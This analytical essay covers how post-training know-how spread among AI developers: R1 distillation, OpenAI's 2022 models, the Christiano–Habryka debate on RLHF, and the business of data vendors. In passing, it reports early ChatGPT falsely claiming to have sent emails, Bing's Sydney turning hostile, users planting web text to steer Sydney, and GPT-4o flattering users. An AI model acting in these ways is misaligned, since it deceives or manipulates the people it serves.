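AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition. Its 2024 papers had only 30 problems, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little. MATH500 is also a weak test here, because Light-R1's developers found some of its problems in several public training datasets. Only the LIMO and Light-R1 reports describe properly removing test problems from their training data.

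Choosing the training examples took skill. Light-R1's team started with a million math problems, kept about 76,000 that a small model often failed, and later picked out about 3,000 harder ones for a second round. Bespoke Labs, building another dataset, found that a rule-based checker kept only 25% of R1's solutions, while a small OpenAI model acting as judge kept 73%. Zhang and colleagues collected these lessons in a survey that later teams could start from.

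Distillation transferred much more ability in these projects than it had in 2023. The base models were stronger, and R1's answers included worked solutions that a developer could check. The projects also concentrated on mathematics and code instead of copying everything a chatbot could do. Gudibande and colleagues had already seen hints that a narrower goal helps, since training on a narrow set of factual questions closed more than half the gap to ChatGPT. The newer results therefore extend their findings more than contradict them, though nobody has separated the effects of better base models, better examples and a narrower goal.

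American laboratories have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. The R1 reproductions make it plausible that a company could gain a lot this way, but they don't show that any particular company did so, or how much of its performance came from copying. A laboratory can make copying harder by hiding its model's reasoning, although customers still receive the answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that researchers had no access to the reasoning chains of o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. Anyone imitating o1 would therefore have had much less to learn from than someone imitating R1, who could train on its full reasoning.

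Some groups tried to reproduce R1's reinforcement learning instead of training on its solutions. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), which reviews these efforts, reports that a model of about 7 billion parameters scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a record at the time for open attempts to apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. DeepSeek's distilled model of that size scored 55.5%. The two models differed in more than their training method, but the gap suggests that access to a strong model's solutions helped a small project more than knowing the algorithm did.

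Researchers tried many variations on PPO and GRPO, along with different data mixtures and reward rules, because DeepSeek had not said which choices mattered most. DeepSeek also withheld its training data, so even people who only wanted to understand R1 couldn't tell which examples had produced a given behavior.

The open projects came closest to DeepSeek on tasks where a computer could check the answers. About 200,000 of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples covered writing, role-playing and other general tasks. Of the eight outside datasets that Zhang and colleagues compare, only AM's includes such examples. The fast reproduction of R1's mathematics is therefore weak evidence that outsiders could have matched its writing and conversation as quickly. Developers still depend most on human judgment for those abilities.

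## Released products compared, and what their builders say

The chatbots and models that OpenAI and Microsoft released in 2022 and 2023 are useful evidence because customers choose products rather than test scores, though neither company designed them as an experiment. The developers tuned some of them differently, but the products also differed in base model, interface and price, and people who knew them well disagreed about which difference mattered.

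### Two OpenAI models from 2022

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was available by March 2022. Its successor, text-davinci-003, came out in late November, a few days before ChatGPT. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained the older model by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and highly scored model answers, and the newer one with PPO against a reward model. Scale AI had supplied OpenAI with labelers, so it had a reason to praise the newer model but less reason to misdescribe the training.

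OpenAI's index of its models matches this account. OpenAI called the older technique FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". The model learned to imitate only human-written answers and model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Both models therefore learned from human judgments, so comparing them shows, at most, what a reward model and PPO add to a simpler way of using those judgments. The comparison may understate even that, because the top-rated answers came from various OpenAI models, which could have included some already trained with PPO.

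The best models in the 2022 InstructGPT paper used PPO, but the index lists text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under FeedME, a supervised method, and only text-davinci-003 under PPO. So for most of 2022, the main instruction-following models OpenAI sold were apparently trained without PPO, the most difficult step of its published method.

Paul Christiano led much of OpenAI's early work on human feedback. In the discussion below his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he wrote that side-by-side comparisons he had seen of the 2022 models suggested text-davinci-003 was better than text-davinci-002 by a real but modest amount. A developer who had used OpenAI's models on most days for about a year found a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but was less sure about the improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. The larger improvement can't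 be attributed to supervised fine-tuning alone, because text-davinci-002 also had a newer base model, GPT-3.5.

The two 2022 models shared that base model, but text-davinci-003 could have benefited from newer data as well as from PPO because, according to the index, OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time. Outsiders also found it hard to tell from a model's answers whether OpenAI had used PPO. At least one researcher had blamed human-feedback training for text-davinci-002's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time, before learning that OpenAI had not used PPO on that model.

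| Product | Base model | Tuning | How people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of human-written and top-rated answers | API |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO against a reward model | API |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | PPO, with conversations added to the data | Free chat window |
| Bing Chat ("Sydney") | GPT-4 | Not published | Chat window connected to web search |

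### What was new in ChatGPT

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), the people who built it mostly described a small improvement in the model, which suggests that a better training method does not explain that success. Jan Leike said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, who led the project, said it did about as well as earlier models on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and usable.

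The creators did describe one important change to the training. OpenAI had added conversations to the data, which one of them said turned out to have "a big positive impact". According to OpenAI's release announcement, the trainers who wrote these conversations could consult suggestions written by a model. Adding conversations was a minor technical change, and standard benchmarks might not have captured what users gained from it.

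Schulman gave a fuller history to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024). GPT-3.5 finished training at the start of 2022, and Schulman's team spent most of the year turning it into a chat assistant. Google had already described the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman remembered them as better at playing a character than at practical tasks such as revising code. OpenAI's main reinforcement-learning effort at the time focused on instruction-following models. When GPT-4 finished training in August, the first tuned versions were so impressive that people at OpenAI paid less attention to chat for a while. The team later combined the instruction data with the chat data.

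Schulman thought the chat format had made the labelers' job easier. Earlier labelers had the vague task of judging whether a model had completed a text helpfully. Most people already have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so they could judge a conversation more easily, and the model's behavior became more consistent. Because the chat interface both helped sell the model and improved its training data, it is difficult to divide the credit between the product and the tuning.

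Some improvements needed very little data. Early versions of ChatGPT would falsely claim to have sent an email or called an Uber for the user. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model saying it couldn't do such things were enough to correct this, and that the correction extended to abilities the examples didn't mention. Any company could have afforded 30 examples, but it would first have needed to notice the fault and guess that so few would be enough.

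### Christiano and Habryka on what mattered

Christiano's January 2023 post defended his work on human-feedback training. Critics worried about AI safety had argued that this work made AI products more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and developers had cruder ways to fix many obvious faults. He said RLHF would matter more over time, but that other people would have developed it by then anyway.

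Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where Christiano published the post, and was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF.

Habryka's comparison left out the change of base model. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had made significant improvements between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and he listed other differences he thought mattered more than PPO. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with the public instead of serving developers, and had made it much easier to try. The public had also not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He expected them to catch up by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought supervised training on good dialogs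 would have had a very similar effect.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing ChatGPT with different alternatives. In an invented example, a chatbot would earn 10 with no tuning, 90 with good supervised training and 100 with RLHF. RLHF then adds 90 over the untuned model but only 10 over the supervised one. Habryka's first comment compared ChatGPT with GPT-3, while Christiano asked what developers would have used instead of RLHF. Christiano's comparison is more useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a reward model and PPO. It doesn't show that human feedback had little value, because people would also have had to write or select the good dialogs for supervised training.

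Habryka also doubted that supervised training would have been good enough. He thought that RLHF could train a model towards a wider range of goals, and that people would find it much harder to produce suitable example conversations. He believed that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that RLHF made this easier to control. Christiano answered that written examples allow more precise control and that the earlier chatbots had suffered mainly from much weaker base models. He accepted that supervised fine-tuning was worse than RLHF, but the two still disagreed about how much worse it was and whether the difference would have mattered to the product's success.

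Another participant guessed that the two methods differ only a little in producing good answers but more in avoiding bad ones. If so, comparisons of average quality would understate the commercial value of RLHF, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot has to consider its worst answers as well as its typical ones.

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether another developer would soon have done the same thing. Habryka said that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up its own RLHF system, and he discounted it because many of its staff came from OpenAI. But DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had started OpenAI's team for tuning language models, so Sparrow is also weak evidence of independent discovery. Christiano thought that Schulman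 would have built ChatGPT, or something equally good, without the earlier safety research. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman had safety motives too. Meta's fast progress in 2023 can't settle the question, because by then every large technology company knew from ChatGPT that there was a market.

Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing on the $10 billion estimate. Christiano had objected that if one product counted for so much, the effects of everything else that influenced AI investment would add up to far more than the actual variation. Habryka explained that he meant all AI spending in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably agree to this as an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole.

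Christiano also corrected his own objection. Independent influences partly cancel out, so their variances add up, but their sizes do not. If 100 independent factors each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, the typical combined change is

$$\sqrt{100\times(\$10\text{ billion})^2}=\$100\text{ billion},$$

and not $1,000 billion. Many separate events can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without exceeding the variation that people observe. The calculation makes Habryka's estimate possible but doesn't support his further claim that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Neither man had measured that share.

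Christiano and Habryka both had a personal stake in the answer. Christiano was defending several years of his own research, and it would have been uncomfortable for him to conclude that it had greatly accelerated AI. Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and he saw ChatGPT as proof that he was right. In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. He still thought people overestimated how much RLHF changed models' behavior compared with the training methods developers would otherwise have used.

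### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users found that it sometimes called itself Sydney and could become hostile or declare strong emotions. Habryka thought Sydney provided the comparison his argument had lacked. He believed that Microsoft had spent a few months training it with the best available method other than RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable".

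Habryka based this on guesses by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer with no inside knowledge of the training, and said that his conclusion depended on them. Even if Branwen was right about the missing RLHF, Sydney and ChatGPT differed in other important ways. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been running on GPT-4, a stronger base model than ChatGPT's. Sydney also searched the web while it answered, and one participant in the discussion noted that users were putting text online for it to find in order to steer its answers. ChatGPT had no search function, so people could not steer it this way.

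Microsoft may also have done the supervised training badly. Someone replying to Habryka observed that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of LaMDA did not, although their developers had trained both without RLHF. Habryka found this explanation plausible but remained skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft only added more supervised training, Sydney would still make substantially worse mistakes than ChatGPT.

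Schulman's interview with Patel further weakens the argument from Sydney. He said that OpenAI's first internal tuned versions of GPT-4 used the company's full instruction-following system, its main reinforcement-learning project, but still hallucinated a lot and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". A GPT-4 chatbot could apparently behave like Sydney even after training with that system, so such behavior is not a reliable sign that the developer skipped RLHF.

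Microsoft also did not have to abandon the product. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions that Sydney had already been changed to keep it in the role of a friendly search assistant, though more crudely than ChatGPT had. Microsoft also limited conversations to five turns, because long ones were more likely to go wrong. These fixes made the chatbot less useful for a time, but Microsoft could apply them quickly.

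Microsoft's Sydney is evidence that a strong base model, a chat window and the backing of a very large company were not enough to make a chatbot behave well. Microsoft still needed suitable training or effective restrictions. The case doesn't show whether Sydney needed PPO, better conversations to imitate, or more time in testing.

### Schulman on whether others could catch up

Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public service for fine-tuning models. Schulman thought that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", but not by training once on answers written by people. The model may not be able to reproduce even excellent human answers well. The outsider would have had to collect the model's own answers, have people edit them, train on the edited versions and repeat this several times.

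Schulman's account partly supports Christiano's claim about supervised training on good dialogs, because Schulman believed that a team could have come close without PPO. But he also said that the work would have been far from trivial, and that repeated editing resembles reinforcement learning more than ordinary imitation does. A team that knew only the general idea of supervised fine-tuning might have stopped after the first round and concluded that the method didn't work.

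Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released an instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning. Schulman said that putting a chat interface on it would also have come decently close to ChatGPT. That model wrote well, especially poetry, but was worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and recognizing what it couldn't do. Its strengths suggest that the chat interface accounted for much of ChatGPT's appeal, though OpenAI's chat data also improved on its weaknesses.

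Later versions of GPT-4 showed how much a company could gain by continuing to tune a model. Patel said that the current version was about 100 Elo points ahead of the original, and Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-100/400}}\approx 0.64,$$

so people would prefer the newer version in about 64% of comparisons, if there were no ties. Schulman credited the improvement to a mixture of better data, more data, new kinds of annotation and further rounds of releasing models and collecting data from their use. He didn't say how much each contributed. The last of these favors a company that already has many users, since each release gives it new material for the next one.

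When Patel asked whether skill at post-training protected companies from competition, Schulman called it "something of a moat". He said the work is complex and takes many skilled people, who rely heavily on tacit and organizational knowledge. This is close to Collins's explanation of why laboratories struggled to build the TEA laser from written instructions. Schulman's description of a good researcher also fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument about prior knowledge. He looked for people who understood algorithms, data collection and language models, and who were willing to change their minds when an experiment contradicted them.

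Schulman then said a rival could get around the moat by training on answers from another company's model or by using that model to judge its own. He expected some smaller companies to do this and said it "catches you up to a large extent". He thought terms of service and pride probably held larger companies back. The 2023 imitation experiments suggested that this shortcut would be most useful to a company that already had a good base model.

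A developer might even copy a rival by accident. Schulman suspected that some hired labelers were pasting their tasks into a chatbot they liked and submitting its answers. This could help explain why chatbots from different companies had started to sound alike. It would also mean that companies paying for human judgment were sometimes unknowingly getting answers from another company's tuned model.

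Schulman ran OpenAI's post-training team, so he had reason to stress how difficult the work was. His admission that rivals could largely catch up by copying is more persuasive because it makes his team's advantage look smaller. He was also speaking two years after the events, when ChatGPT's success had made some decisions look wiser than they may have seemed at the time. But his account of the difficulty doesn't contradict what he said in 2023, because a product can improve a great deal without its benchmark scores changing much.

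### McGrath on data and algorithms

By late 2025, developers were relying heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses answers that can be checked. Josh McGrath, a post-training researcher at OpenAI, compared this with RLHF in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025). He called both policy gradient methods, meaning they adjust a model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In his view, they differ mainly in the data that determine the reward and in how far developers can trust that reward.

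McGrath described reward signals as varying in trustworthiness. The solution to a polynomial is near the trustworthy end because it is either right or wrong, while a prediction of what people will like is less reliable. The more strongly developers train against a reward, the more its errors matter, as OpenAI's 2020 summarizers had shown. McGrath complained that academic papers focused on the mathematics of optimization, although he thought the real innovation was in where the data came from. Work on data is harder to present as a tidy story in a paper.

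McGrath gave GRPO as an example. When DeepSeek published it, he saw it as a somewhat more efficient algorithm and only later appreciated its wider influence. He was more interested in DeepSeek's use of correct math answers as a reliable reward. His view fits experiments by Ivison and colleagues, which found larger differences between datasets than between PPO and DPO. His example also suggests that published papers may mislead outsiders about where to spend their effort, even when everything in them is accurate.

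Running the training was also difficult. McGrath explained that in the first stage of training, many machines process text and return a single number that measures the model's error. Reinforcement learning has more moving parts, because the model works on many different tasks and each may need its own grading system. If a run looks wrong after midnight, the person watching it may have to quickly understand unfamiliar code from colleagues or outside partners. McGrath used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to help. After he spent 30 or 40 minutes describing a task, Codex could do several hours of his work in about 15 minutes. Tools like this may make some engineering skill less scarce, although he still had to know what to ask for.

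McGrath gave Latent Space few details about OpenAI's methods. He declined to discuss how much of the work involved outside partners, and joked that he and his friends at Anthropic and DeepMind told each other only that they were working on "stuff and things", though they did complain to one another about how hard it was to keep up with the infrastructure. McGrath had worked on choosing training data before he joined OpenAI, which may partly explain why he valued data so highly. Outsiders would also find it hard to check his claim, because the datasets that would prove it are private. But he had no obvious reason to play down algorithms.

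### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI made a serious mistake with reward signals in April 2025, more than two years after it released ChatGPT. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

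OpenAI said on 2 May that it had made several changes that each looked helpful, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an added reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

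OpenAI did not publish its numbers, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from users' votes gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The main reward alone favors honesty. If the developer averages the two rewards, the honest answer gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training now favors flattery. Only the weight given to each signal has changed, and the developer has to choose those weights because neither the reward-model loss nor the PPO objective determines them.

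OpenAI's main checks did not catch the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. But a trial that measures whether users like an answer can have the same flaw as a reward built from users' votes. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

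The testers' unease is a good example of tacit knowledge, since they could tell something was wrong before anyone could measure it. Their skill had little value to OpenAI in this case because the company's procedure let it put the numbers ahead of their judgment. Know-how in a large company therefore includes deciding whose judgment can stop a release.

The mistake also shows a limit to the advantage of having many users. A small rival can't buy the thumbs-up votes of ChatGPT users, but OpenAI had to learn how much to trust those votes. Ivison and colleagues had had a similar problem with public votes from Chatbot Arena.

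OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions before release. Competitors could learn from these published lessons without making the same mistake, but each would still have to find the right balance of rewards for its own model.

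## What firms pay for and what they keep secret

Companies' spending and secrecy are evidence of what they think is valuable in post-training. A developer is unlikely to spend a billion dollars a year on something it considers worthless, or to hide something it thinks every rival already has. But it can misjudge value, and the price it pays also depends on how many suppliers want the work.

### What developers buy

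In 2022, labelers mostly wrote example answers and ranked a model's answers. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, calls data on which answers people prefer "a crude signal". By 2025, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), people in the industry worried that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable to be very useful. Coding was an exception because a computer can check whether a program runs. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars for professionals in many fields to write strict standards for work that cannot be tested automatically, such as a financial analysis.

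The Chinese news site describes a worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a project run by the vendor Mercor. They spent hours on each task, writing questions someone might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal.

Developers also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practices a task and receives an automatic score. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on Chinese and American data companies, gives the example of a boss who says only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to meet someone. To train a model on this request, a vendor has to build a fake mailbox, calendar and booking system that respond to what the model does and reset after each attempt. Experts then write scoring rules that define a good result, sometimes more than a hundred for one task.

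The 2026 spending figures for these products help show how much of the money vendors keep and how easily developers can replace those vendors. They can't show what preference labels were worth to OpenAI in 2022, because arranging a trip is a different skill from writing an answer that people like, and the model learns it from a different kind of reward.

### Meta's investment in Scale AI

Scale AI supplied labelers for all three of OpenAI's early human-feedback projects. Its reported 2024 revenue was $870 million, but by then a less well-known competitor, Surge AI, had overtaken it with more than $1 billion. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, has said that it was profitable almost from its first day. *Feeding the machine* describes Surge's workforce as smaller and more carefully recruited than Scale's, with tighter quality controls and pay of around $30 an hour. Surge's success is some evidence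 that skill at managing labelers has commercial value, although demand from OpenAI and its rivals was so strong that a less careful vendor might have grown quickly too.

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other important employees. The price valued the whole company at about $29 billion, or more than 33 times its 2024 revenue.

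ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), citing Time magazine, puts each leading developer's spending on annotation at roughly $1 billion a year. At that rate, Meta's $14.3 billion would have covered about 14 years of annotation. Meta was probably also paying for other things, such as Wang and his colleagues or a share of Scale's future profits. Nobody outside the deal can tell how much each contributed to the price.

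Scale then lost some of its other customers. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of technology news, reported that OpenAI had stopped using the company because Scale's tie to Meta created a conflict of interest. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, also planned to leave. Buteau attributes the split to rival laboratories' worries that strategic and technical information would leak.

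Google and OpenAI would not have left Scale so readily if only Scale could do the work. But their reason for leaving suggests that vendors see valuable information about a developer's plans. A vendor's staff read the developer's instructions to labelers and learn which faults the developer is trying to fix, and the developer can't easily take back that knowledge by switching vendors.

### Revenue, run rate and margin

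Mercor, among other companies, may have gained from Scale's losses. It started in 2023 as a hiring platform and now recruits experts to produce training data. SiliconANGLE, citing TechCrunch, reported that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September.

In July 2026 The Information reported, citing financial documents, that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. That puts its 2025 revenue at about $361 million. Companies that develop AI models accounted for $559 million of the first-half revenue, or about 91%.

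*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds that Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors and that its run rate in June was $2 billion. The summary wrongly presents the 70% increase as growth over the first half of 2025. Inc. Russia cites a TechCrunch report that gives both gross and net run rates for micro1, a smaller vendor.

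| Vendor and period | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Scale AI, 2024 | $870 million | Revenue for the year | *Feeding the machine* |
| Surge AI, 2024 | About $1.2 billion | Revenue for the year | 硅星人Pro, citing Forbes |
| Mercor, 2025 | About $361 million | Gross revenue for the year | Calculated from The Information |
| Mercor, January to June 2026 | $614 million | Gross revenue for six months | The Information |
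| Mercor, June 2026 | $2 billion | Gross run rate | 茄子 |
| micro1, 2026 | $500 million | Gross run rate | Inc. Russia |
| micro1, 2026 | $150–200 million | Net run rate | Inc. Russia |

A run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Mercor's $2 billion run rate therefore means it took in about $167 million in June, compared with a monthly average of about $102 million over the first six months. The run rate will match a full year's revenue only if every month is like June. In September 2025, Mercor's run rate was above $450 million, but its revenue for that whole year was about $90 million less than that.

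Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including money the vendor passes on to its workers. According to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, Mercor defended reporting revenue this way as common accounting practice that Surge and Scale also follow. After Mercor pays contractors two thirds of its $614 million, roughly $205 million is left for its own staff, computing and other costs, and any profit. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

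Inc. Russia's report on micro1 gives inconsistent figures. It puts micro1's share at 60% to 70%, which would be $300 million to $350 million of a $500 million run rate. But it also gives a net figure of $150 million to $200 million, which is only 30% to 40%, about the same share as Mercor keeps.

Vendors' revenue is small compared with that of the developers they serve. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that all of China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together report, which implies about $107 billion for the two companies. Mercor's June run rate is less than 2% of that, and it has other customers besides them. The figures come from different months, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

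### Who holds the scarce skill

Mercor charges developers only modestly more than it pays its experts, which suggests that developers are mainly paying for the experts' time and knowledge. If Mercor's way of organizing experts were both essential and hard to copy, it could charge much more. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* argues that data startups seem to have no lasting defense against competition, and reports that Anthropic has tried many of them. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* calls such companies important but "not absolutely crucial" and notes that customers have sometimes cut their spending.

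Developers can also end work abruptly. Katya had worked on her Mercor project for two days when it stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. According to 硅星人Pro, developers have started training models with and without a vendor's data to see whether it helps, and some have blacklisted vendors whose data was disorganized. Vendors look for experts and tasks in each profession, while the developer does the final quality check. Part of the skill is therefore knowing what data to order and whether the data helped, as Meta found when it compared vendors' data for Llama 2.

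However, low margins could have other causes. Mercor depends on a few large customers, who could bargain hard even with a skilled supplier. It may also have kept its prices low to grow faster. It expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, although it made these forecasts while trying to attract investors.

Data can also be worth a lot to a developer when the vendor's margin is low. Suppose a dataset costs $10 million to make and would earn a developer $100 million. If only one vendor can make it, that vendor can charge almost $100 million, but if five can, competition pushes the price down towards $10 million and the developer keeps most of the benefit. In Teece's terms, the ability to make the dataset is closer to a generic asset when several vendors have it.

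Investors have been more optimistic about vendors than Palazzolo is. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor's November 2026 funding round valued it at $20 billion, ten times its June run rate and about 30 times the part of that run rate it keeps after paying contractors. The investors may expect Mercor to develop skills that are harder to replace, or simply to keep growing. Mercor has been moving beyond supplying experts. Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reports that in July Mercor bought a startup that designs reinforcement-learning environments.

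### Selling the same data to several customers

Vendors can earn much more from data they make once and sell repeatedly. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, describe data as nonrival, meaning one company can use it without leaving less for others. According to Inc. Russia, micro1 earns a gross margin of 80% to 90% on data it can sell to several customers.

A hypothetical example shows why that margin is so high. A vendor spends $1 million on a dataset and sells it to one developer for $1.5 million, for a margin of 33%, about the same as Mercor's. If it sells copies to five developers at that price, it takes in $7.5 million on the same $1 million of spending, and its margin rises to 87%. The increase comes from keeping the right to resell the dataset, not from greater skill at making data.

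Some developers pay for datasets that their competitors cannot buy. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that the company designs some datasets with a single laboratory for that laboratory's exclusive use, and sells others to several customers, who share the cost of the experts, software and checking. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of American vendors' sales to China, American laboratories may pay up to four or five times as much for an exclusive product.

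In the example, a vendor that gave up sales to four other developers would want five times the ordinary price. The extra charge may therefore reflect the lost sales more than any special quality in the data. But a developer that agrees to pay the extra charge must believe that keeping the data from rivals is worth at least four times the ordinary price. This is unusually direct evidence that some developers value data for the lead it gives them as well as for its usefulness.

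A vendor that signs an exclusive contract still keeps what it learns from the work. ChinaTalk gives the example of a vendor that builds a copy of PowerPoint in which a model can practice making slides. The first version may have bugs, or its scoring rules may reward the wrong behavior. Even if the vendor can't sell the same copy to a competitor, it can avoid those mistakes when it builds a similar one. Surge advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

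Know-how about the TEA laser spread through visits and staff exchanges, but a vendor can pass on experience without anyone changing jobs, because the same employees serve one developer after another.

Some vendors can also teach customers how to use their data. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, in September 2026 Mercor published a guide to training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 specialist-written tasks. After training, the model solved 27.29% of a separate 480-task benchmark on its first attempt, up from 16.11%. Mercor ran this test on its own product, so a customer might gain less. Still, a developer that buys the tasks with such a guide also gets some implementation know-how.

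### Sales to Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers are among the buyers. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, the Bosnian edition's account of a Forbes investigation, reports that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. According to EconoTimes, Forbes got this estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers data labeling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for reinforcement-learning environments.

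The known sales of individual vendors account for at most about $100 million of the $500 million. ChinaTalk cites a Forbes report that China supplied 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor's revenue for the whole half-year was $614 million, so its revenue from China that quarter was at most about $12 million, or $49 million a year. ChinaTalk also mentions a report that another vendor, AfterQuery, gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China. The remaining $400 million would have to come from other vendors, such as Surge and Turing, unless the estimate is too high.

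Even $500 million would be small beside the $139 billion that Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese firms to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026, although the two figures cover different groups of companies and the smaller one leaves out Chinese vendors. But cost is a poor measure of value. Lambert told Forbes that data quality matters more to a model's competitiveness than anything except computing power, although developers spend far less on it.

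Buying data that a leading laboratory has already used may save a developer a lot of testing. ChinaTalk describes reports that Chinese laboratories buy exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they already know the data is good. According to EconoTimes, the research company SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. But 硅星人Pro, relying partly on a data vendor, reports that Moonshot's Kimi team rarely buys outside data. Neither account includes an experiment showing how well the models would have done without American data.

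ChinaTalk named nine vendors, but its evidence varied among them, and EconoTimes warns that the list doesn't establish that all nine sold environments. ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba.

In December 2026, the founders of two rivals, micro1 and Scale AI, criticized Mercor for selling to Chinese customers, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue, and he denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The founder of micro1 says his company doesn't sell to Chinese developers, so he could gain customers from the dispute. Mercor's figure of less than 1% and Forbes' 2% may both be right if they cover different periods.

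Mercor intends to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to attract Chinese developers among other customers, according to two people with knowledge of the plan cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. An office near those customers would make it easier for Mercor's staff to work closely with them and pass on know-how.

### What developers keep secret

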